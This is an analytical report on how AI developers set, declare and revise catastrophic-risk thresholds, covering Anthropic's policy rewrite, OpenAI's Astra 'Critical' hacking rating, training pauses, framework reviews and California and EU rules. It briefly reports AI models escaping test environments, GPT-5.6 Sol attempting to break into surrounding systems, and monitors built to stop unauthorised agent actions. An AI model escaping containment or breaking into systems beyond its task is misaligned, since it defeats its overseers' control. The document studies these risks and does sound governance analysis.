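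In its announcement, Anthropic argued that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models come out before such studies finish.

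Anthropic also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy, so it kept the stricter ones and admitted that it couldn't promise to implement them alone.

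Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that making unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. But Anthropic concedes in the policy itself that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

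Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and one of his main arguments for it has little to do with competitors. As GovAI explains it, the old policy gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would require the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This is a serious objection to any policy in which a company judges its own models. However, the new policy reduces the incentive largely by making the consequences of crossing a threshold milder, and an outside judge could have reduced it while leaving those consequences in place.

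Karnofsky also argues that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely years in advance, and that they do better with ambitious goals they can revise. He says the situation might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it down as much as necessary. He thinks that without that support, demanding too much can backfire.

thezvi agrees that it was better to abandon the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. But he argues that Anthropic had benefited from people believing in them. Staff had used the policy to answer critics, sometimes dismissively, and he thinks that breaking such promises makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. He also sees a large difference between the old clause, which was for emergencies, and a policy of holding back only if every relevant competitor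 does. Anthropic could now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold without the safeguards it recommends.

Kaplan said Anthropic was committed to doing "as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. thezvi replied that "reality does not grade on a curve." He expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and he has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time.

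The three-developer example shows why the change of starting point matters. Suppose all three start with safeguards and follow something like Anthropic's old rule, each keeping its safeguards unless it knows that a rival has none. None has a reason to drop them, so the risk stays at 0.1%. Now suppose all three start without safeguards, and each adds them only when it has strong evidence that all the others have them. None adds them first, so the risk stays at 1%. The companies could have the same beliefs about the danger in both cases.

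This exaggerates what Anthropic did, because it kept its existing protections and promised to hold back if it had a clear lead. The new starting point applies to stronger safeguards that it hasn't yet built. If Anthropic is right that it can't build some of them alone, the old rule would have led it to pause for a long time or invoke the escape clause, rather than release a model with those safeguards.

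It is harder to judge whether a unilateral pause would be worthwhile. It would reduce misuse very little if attackers could use a rival's equally capable model, and Anthropic might lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. But it would remove one potentially misaligned model and might persuade others to act. OpenAI's training pauses in August 2026 showed that competition doesn't rule out every costly delay.

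GovAI's commentators were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more favourable. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome the promise to match competitors' better safeguards. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk wouldn't get the same reaction. They add that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if the underlying problem is that companies can't act alone.

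GovAI also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's reasons may not apply to those companies. A developer far behind the leaders, for instance, can't argue that pausing would deprive the world of a leading safety research programme.

### Conditional rules and herding

A company can use a competitor-contingent clause without herding. In the example, Birch still thought its model was as dangerous as before, but dropped its safeguards because Alder's decision had changed what they could achieve. This is a payoff externality, as described earlier, and is compatible with a fully independent risk analysis. Birch would be herding if it took Alder's decision as a sign that the danger was smaller than Birch's own evidence suggested.

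Copying a rival should look different from responding to marginal risk when the rival's change doesn't affect attackers' options. If Alder removes the safeguards from an old model that is no use to a bioterrorist, Birch's marginal risk stays the same. If Birch loosens its own safeguards anyway and points to Alder, it is copying. Or suppose all three companies are unguarded, attackers can switch freely between them, and Alder restores its safeguards. Birch can't reduce the risk by following while Cedar remains unguarded, so if it follows, it must have another reason, such as its reputation or the hope that Cedar will come next.

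Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards is closer to learning than to herding, because it requires strong evidence that the competitor's safeguard reduces risk.

Google DeepMind's security test is harder to classify. If similar models are easy to steal, thieves gain little by stealing Google DeepMind's, so marginal risk can justify matching its rivals' weak security. But the test also lets the company treat its security as adequate when it only matches that of well-protected rivals. Marginal risk can't justify that, because thieves can't easily steal those rivals' models either. The company would be trusting that its rivals had chosen the right level of security, and they may have chosen it by looking at one another's.

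## When companies declare a threshold crossed

When a company builds a model that might have crossed one of its thresholds, it must decide how much evidence is enough and what to say in public. In the summer of 2025, three developers announced that their models were near or past a threshold for biological weapons. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted models that were unusually good at hacking.

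| Date | Developer and model | Danger | What the developer declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology | It had "not yet determined" whether the model needed stronger protections |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI, successors to o3 | Biology | It expected some of them to reach High |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology | It was treating the model as High |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biology | The model had reached an early warning level |
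| February 2026 | OpenAI, its first such model | Hacking | It was treating the model as High |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | The model was too good at hacking for general release |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Hacking | It could not rule out Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Hacking | The model met the Critical threshold |

### Biology in the summer of 2025

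Anthropic went first. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the company's announcement to 22 May and describes two of the new ASL-3 protections: a filter, and a limit on outgoing data that makes it harder to steal the whole model. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 protections, so it was setting protections model by model rather than tightening them all at once.

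According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined this for Opus 4, but it did not say that the model was dangerous. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a TIME article, published early and then temporarily withdrawn, which reported that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons.

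OpenAI gave its notice 27 days later, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. BGR noted that o3 was still below that level. The forecast came true within weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes ChatGPT agent, released that July, as the first model the company "treated as" High in biology. Google DeepMind's warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was milder, because the company's early warning level sits below its critical one.

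OpenAI was still using the phrase "treated as" more than a year later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treated the company's newest model as High in biology as a precaution and said that laboratory studies with volunteers might change this conclusion. OpenAI based the rating mainly on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because Astra refuses many such questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

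| Test | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Expert score OpenAI compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Fixing published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra beat the experts on three of the four tests. But it beat them on the third test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct, and OpenAI thinks the third and fourth tests may have become too easy to be useful. Without those two, Astra beat the experts on one test and not on the other. The tests also compare a model with experts, while the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI's decision to keep the strong safeguards is sensible, but the scores alone were not enough to decide it.

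### How much doubt is enough

Anthropic and OpenAI used the same reasoning in their 2025 declarations. Each company raised its safeguards because it could no longer show that its model was safe, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

This choice can affect the timing of a declaration more than the model does. Suppose Alder and Birch have identical models and agree about the evidence. In January, both estimate a 5% chance that their models have crossed the threshold, and their estimates rise by 5 percentage points a month. Alder declares a crossing as soon as the chance reaches 10%, which happens in February. Birch waits until a crossing is more likely than not, which happens in November. They declare nine months apart only because they tolerate different amounts of doubt.

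Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their declarations within about ten weeks of one another, although Google DeepMind's concerned a lower level. So they were probably demanding similar amounts of evidence. That standard of proof could have spread between companies. Anthropic had required a positive case that its models were far enough below its thresholds since October 2024, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. But requiring such a case is also the obvious response for any company whose tests have stopped being informative, and that may have happened to every company at once. OpenAI's virology questions, for example, come from SecureBio, which also helped xAI build its test.

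### Hacking in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking capability in February 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a company can apply safeguards even where it has not set a threshold.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had decided the previous night, after only a few days of testing, that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It isolated the model's test environments and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. By 1 September, OpenAI was saying outright that Astra met the threshold.

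In the most demanding test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, and left it to work. After 29 hours it had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the browser's usual defences, and asked Astra to attack the official one, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

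Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI treated this as weaker evidence because it suspected that the model had memorized some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public too recently to be in Astra's training data. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

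The case for Critical was strong but not conclusive. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts had tested a browser and an operating system. An outside company, Irregular, found that Astra could break into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have cited that result to justify keeping Astra at High. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the August decision as "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*).

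Astra's safeguards addressed both malicious users and the model itself. In tests with known tricks for getting round a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also set up monitors that can stop the model when it seems to be doing something unauthorised. In one test, the models had very hard tasks and an opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

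Other developers could not easily have made the same declaration, because xAI had no numerical threshold for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's single level depends on expected harm rather than ability alone.

### Whether similar ability explains the timing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, their models should cross similar thresholds within a few months of each other even if no company copies another. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent about eight weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, and it first suspected that Astra was Critical about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Both gaps are about as long as one would expect without copying.

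Release schedules alone could produce a gap of several weeks. Suppose two companies gain the same dangerous ability on the same day, and each announces it with its next model, which comes out at a random time in the following 90 days. The chance that their announcements are at least 56 days apart is

(34 / 90)² ≈ 14%.

So the eight weeks between Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent would be on the long side for two equally capable companies, but not strange.

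A better test would give both companies' models the same tasks at the time of each declaration. Irregular and SecureBio compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so their results can't show how far apart OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were, but they do show whether OpenAI's ratings change with its models' abilities. On Irregular's test of finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86, and OpenAI raised its cybersecurity rating from High to Critical. SecureBio's biology results were mixed, and OpenAI left its biology rating unchanged. Astra set a record on virology questions, scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and did worse on another test (61.6% against 67.6%).

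We would expect that if a company bases its ratings on its own evidence. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, whereas a company that mainly followed its rivals' alarms might have raised its rating. Rivals could still have had a smaller influence. After Anthropic announced stronger protections for Opus 4, a rival with a similar model would have looked careless if it said nothing about biology, so OpenAI may have published its notice sooner. But OpenAI probably couldn't have planned all its safeguards in response within four weeks.

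### Declaring a crossing when the safeguards are ready

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on the same day it announced that the model might need them. OpenAI announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that it considered the safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. By then the rating had little downside for OpenAI, and it also advertised the model's capabilities.

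The innocent explanation is that careful companies prepare early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the protections although its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. The suspicious explanation is that companies delay a declaration until it would cause them little disruption. OpenAI's notice of 7 August is evidence against this, because OpenAI issued it before finishing the safeguards and had to stop some of its work as a result. Nothing comparable happened with Opus 4, and the strongest evidence against the innocent explanation in that case is a change Anthropic made to its rules.

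On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic gave a reason for each danger the standard covered. It said the biological threat would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get by tricking the filters than by theft. The few employees who could steal the model added little to that risk. For automated AI research, Anthropic mainly worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

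The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic can fix its filters but can't recall a stolen model. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that someone publishes a trick that defeats the filters, and that Anthropic needs a month to fix it. Suppose also that there is only a 1% chance that an insider steals the model and publishes it, but that attackers can then use it for five years. The expected time for which attackers have an unguarded model is

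- through the filters: 0.20 × 1 month = 0.2 months
- through the insider: 0.01 × 60 months = 0.6 months.

The theft is 20 times less likely but gives attackers three times as much access. These numbers are fictional, and a thief who worked for a government would probably keep the model secret. Still, the example shows that Anthropic's conclusion depends on how long each kind of breach lasts, which Anthropic doesn't mention in its explanation. In its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind recommends security that does cover insiders for a similar biological threshold.

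The timing also suggests fitting. Anthropic could have made the same argument on 31 March, when it last revised the policy, but it did so only when it was about to have to meet the standard. In the March revision, it had already dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That commitment would have come due seven weeks later, with Opus 4. Anthropic explained, correctly, that dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels.

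The timing isn't proof of bad faith, because a company that checks its protections line by line before first using them will find some pointless requirements. Anthropic also published both changes and its reasons. But it seems likely that the approaching launch and the standard influenced each other. There is no sign that a rival influenced the standard. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards had become more alike that month, it would have been a coincidence, resulting from what each company could manage.

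### Two decisions to slow down

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI was also reacting to losing control of models during testing, which Constantin reported had happened at least three times in three weeks.

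Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI stopped a significant number of other tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after adopting new requirements for it, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

On 30 November, Anthropic decided to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

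Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough for them, and that it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

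The six-week delay may be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because other research continues during it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one generation of models and would have spent those six weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know what Anthropic had planned to do in November.

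Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought the delay was small, or that careful companies will win more customers. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that investors always punish caution.

It is unclear whether Anthropic followed OpenAI. The two companies stopped different kinds of training for different stated reasons, more than three months apart. Their decisions also had a common cause. Johnson notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments that summer. OpenAI's delays may also have made it easier for Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic would fall less far behind. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. This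 would be the reverse of the earlier example of the four companies, with one company's caution making it easier for another to be cautious.

Amodei hopes that other companies will follow. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He is describing his own strategy and has every reason to think it works. But if he is right, competition for staff can spread safeguards even to companies that haven't changed their view of the danger. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he also wants a law to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which suggests that he doesn't expect Anthropic's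 example to be enough.

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No company appears to have openly invoked a competitor-contingent clause. OpenAI explained its decisions about Astra in three posts between 7 August and 1 September, and it didn't cite a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own in any of them. Since OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that the company hasn't used the clause. Silence from Google DeepMind would be weaker evidence, because its rules don't require an announcement.

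OpenAI may also have had no opportunity to use the clause for Astra. The clause applies only if another developer has released a Critical model with weaker safeguards, and the obvious candidate, Anthropic, had not released Mythos Preview to the general public. So Astra doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival released such a model first.

Anthropic's delay doesn't fit its promises about competitors either. It had promised to delay if it had a clear lead, but Amodei says the American companies are usually only months apart. Anthropic had kept the freedom to pause in other cases, and it used that freedom here. Rivals still influenced the extent of the delay, since one of Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

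## Where the thresholds come from: own analysis, shared templates or law

A company that worked out its own threshold could show the threat model, the estimates and the amount of risk it decided to accept. Outside reviewers who searched the frameworks for these found a few threat models and hardly any estimates, and no company explained how it had decided what level of risk was acceptable.

### How much analysis the companies show

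The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI. SaferAI compared twelve frameworks using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject as well as possible. A statement that the company "may consider" something scored lower than a firm commitment.

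Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for its policy before the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Even the best companies did poorly on the criteria most relevant to independent analysis.

| What the reviewers looked for | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling, from the AI model to the harm | Meta, 41% | xAI 31%, the other ten between 4% and 29% |
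| A stated limit on acceptable risk | Meta, 22% | OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, almost all the rest below 10% |
| A limit that combines probability and severity | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | No company fully states one |
| A case that thresholds and safeguards together keep the risk within the limit | Google DeepMind, 50% | OpenAI and Meta 25%, six companies at 10% or below |

Meta did best on risk modelling because it describes scenarios in which a model contributes to a catastrophe and traces the possible causes. xAI lists five concrete steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI considers the best published example. But neither company says how likely any step is, so nobody can use their scenarios to calculate a threshold, as the fictional company in the earlier example did when it set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success.

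xAI wants to prevent misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what chance of such a disaster it would accept, so a company that tolerated a one in ten chance per year could adopt OpenAI's definition, and so could one that tolerated only one in a million.

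These low scores reflect how little analysis companies publish, but they may do more in private. SaferAI left out system cards and research papers, where developers report many of their tests. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't publish the estimates. A threshold based on unpublished estimates could be independent, but rivals who copied it would learn nothing about the evidence behind it, which is the condition that allows a cascade to form.

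Publishing a threat model doesn't guarantee good safeguards either. Of the twelve companies, xAI scored second-highest for risk modelling but lowest for treating risks, at 5%.

### What the 54% says about copying

SaferAI's scores are a rough test of how much the companies copy one another, and they suggest that the copying is incomplete. If it were complete, all twelve frameworks would have the same score. Instead, a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, which is triple the typical company's score and 20 points above even Anthropic's. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so the leaders have also not adopted some good ideas from smaller companies.

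Part of this gap could be an artefact of the scoring. Suppose all twelve frameworks were identical and deserved 25% on some criterion, but each had a 1 in 10 chance of meeting a generous reviewer who gave it 50%. At least one would then get 50% with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

The best score would average 43% even though the frameworks were the same. SaferAI's reviewers tried to prevent this by checking one another's scores for consistency, and some of the differences are too large for generosity to explain. The Emirati company G42, for example, scored 90% for having a management risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so its high marks deserve some caution, but a committee either exists or doesn't.)

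These frameworks are therefore not complete copies of one another. Companies could still have copied selectively, because most of the 65 criteria don't concern where a company sets its thresholds. Companies with very different committees and whistleblower rules could still have taken their very similarly worded biological thresholds from the same source.

The gap between the median company and the best available practice also varies by area. In governance, the median company scores 20%, and a company that adopted every leading practice would score 75%. In risk analysis, which developers understand less well, the figures are 17% and 39%, so the gap is much smaller. Imitation under uncertainty would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of good practices to imitate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* favours an explanation like the second, in which companies can adopt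 existing governance practices from banking or aviation, but good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

Reviews like this one may make frameworks more alike. One criterion rewards a company for justifying any departure from industry norms in the risk it accepts. The criterion is sensible, but a company that matches the norm has nothing to justify. A reviewer who applies it is the kind of audience that makes Birch reluctant to disagree with Alder in the reputational model described earlier.

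### Risk limits with numbers

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international risk management standards. Under the standards, an organisation first decides how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and then sets criteria for which risks it will accept. The AI companies mostly go straight to capability thresholds and rarely explain them. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, which explains why it uses a series of levels but not why it set each threshold where it did.

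Aviation shows what an explicit limit looks like. Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for

1,000,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 114,000 years

to reach that total. An engineer can use this limit to work out how reliable each part must be, and another engineer can check the result.

If an AI company derived its thresholds this way, those for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, would also correspond to the same combination of probability and harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds in current frameworks match in this sense.

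In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, which are direct limits on how much risk is acceptable, and use them to help choose capability thresholds. One risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper recommends that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to act on the estimates alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think regulators would ultimately be the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

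The fictional company in the 200-attacker example followed roughly this procedure, and its calculation shows why real companies hesitate to do the same. It multiplied the number of attackers, the rise in each attacker's chance of success, and the number of deaths per attack. If each of the three could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the typical error is about 54-fold (10 to the power of √3). A company this unsure of its own answer has a good reason to look at other companies' thresholds, although those are no more reliable unless they are based on better evidence.

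Researchers are trying to improve the inputs used to set thresholds. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI showed experts how AI models had performed on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked them to estimate the probability of steps in a real attack. This method at least connects test scores to a harm, but the estimates are still opinions, and experts who have read the same papers can make the same mistakes.

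The medical device standard ISO 14971 suggests how AI companies could responsibly borrow thresholds from each other while the science is weak. It lets a manufacturer use the existing risk analysis of a similar device, but only after systematically examining how the differences between the devices could create hazards. Under a similar rule, an AI company could adopt a rival's threshold after checking whether the rival's assumptions about attackers, users and safeguards also held for its own model. The company would then be learning from its rival rather than herding, and it would have a record of the check. Some developers already use similar models as a reference when they plan their tests, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether they examine the differences between models in this way.

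### Shared templates

If the companies didn't derive their thresholds from numbers, the thresholds may be alike partly because the companies had all read the same documents. METR, then known as ARC Evals, supplied the first template. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, but OpenAI credits METR with introducing the idea. METR had advised Anthropic on that policy, and it published a general guide to writing one a week after the policy came out. According to the guide, a company should say which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it needs until then, how it will test for those abilities, what it will do if it finds them, and how outsiders can hold it to these promises.

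Nearly all later frameworks have this outline. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may therefore seem to follow Anthropic in some respects because all three followed METR. But the guide let each company choose its own limits, so it can explain why the frameworks have thresholds but not why the thresholds are similar.

That autumn, before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued guidance that recommended setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI described its planned framework in its reply, just over five weeks after Anthropic published its policy. The government's request explains that timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

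The clearest common cause is a deadline. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and others joined later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published their first frameworks in the first half of February, and xAI published a draft. To someone who didn't know about the deadline, this timing would look like herding.

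These companies published within days of one another, so they can hardly have copied one another's finished texts. Whatever their frameworks share must come from older documents, private conversations or similar thinking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* names six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that signed the pledge but had not published the framework it required.

The Seoul pledge also called on companies to explain how they had decided on their thresholds. SaferAI looked for these explanations, and nearly every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. The companies published the promised documents, which anyone could check for, but largely neglected the explanations that would have shown whether they did their own analysis.

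### The Frontier Model Forum and RAND

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members compare their approaches. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. They closely match OpenAI's five criteria, except that the risk needn't be measurable. Meta had published a similar list in February 2025 and OpenAI published its criteria in April, so the Forum probably collected its members' ideas rather than inventing them. But a company writing its first framework now will see the list presented with the whole industry's authority, and few readers will notice that it probably came from one or two members.

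The Forum hasn't settled whether companies should use a fixed baseline or one that moves with the market. A moving baseline lets small increases add up, as in the earlier example of ten releases, while a fixed one can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are careless. The Forum would like the industry to harmonise its approach.

One option it mentions is for each developer to promise standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and to share enough information about safeguards to make this possible. This would prevent the slide in the example of the three developers if they all made the promise and kept it. It would not correct a shared mistake, such as the first company's guess of 20 attackers instead of 200. A company could still be stricter, but it would need its own analysis to know that it should be.

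RAND provided a different kind of template in 2024, when it published five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Google DeepMind assigns one of these levels to each of its capability thresholds and gives reasons. SaferAI found that only two companies had anything like a measurable security threshold, and Google DeepMind was one of them because it used RAND's scale.

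A shared scale makes companies' documents look more alike, but it also makes their disagreements easier to see. If one company recommends level 2 for a dangerous model and another recommends level 4, an outsider can ask which is right. Two companies that promise "appropriate" security may disagree just as much without anybody noticing. The biological thresholds have no such scale. If companies used a standard trial to measure how many times more often novices succeed with a model's help, each company could keep its own threshold, and outsiders could see how far apart the thresholds were.

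### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules for AI, describes it as the first American state law specifically about transparency and risk management for the most advanced models. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and manage the risks of models they use internally. It doesn't specify how capable a model must be to cross a threshold, or which safeguards must follow.

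The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and of "industry-consensus best practices". A company can therefore comply partly by studying its rivals, and one that ignored them would need to justify doing so.

The European Union's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin and justify accepting the remaining risk. The signatory still decides where each tier begins and how much risk is acceptable.

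### OpenAI's two scales of harm

The influence of law is well suited to testing because the wording of laws is public and their dates are known. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework before either set of rules applied, and wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with them. Comparing the two documents shows roughly what the law changed.

The European Code changed the list of risks OpenAI covers. OpenAI's later document includes all four risks in the Code, including manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework. The document sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The Code could make OpenAI add manipulation to the list, but it couldn't supply an analysis of that risk.

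The Californian law also changed some definitions. OpenAI now counts as loss of control any autonomous conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. The law contains the same four crimes, which would be an odd list for an AI company to draw up by itself. Odd phrases can be evidence of copying, as discussed in an earlier section, and OpenAI's wording here comes from the statute.

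The largest change is in how much harm an incident must cause to count. The Californian law covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's compliance document uses the same numbers. The table compares these numbers with other definitions.

| Definition | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
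| xAI's framework | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" severely harmed | Tens of billions of dollars |
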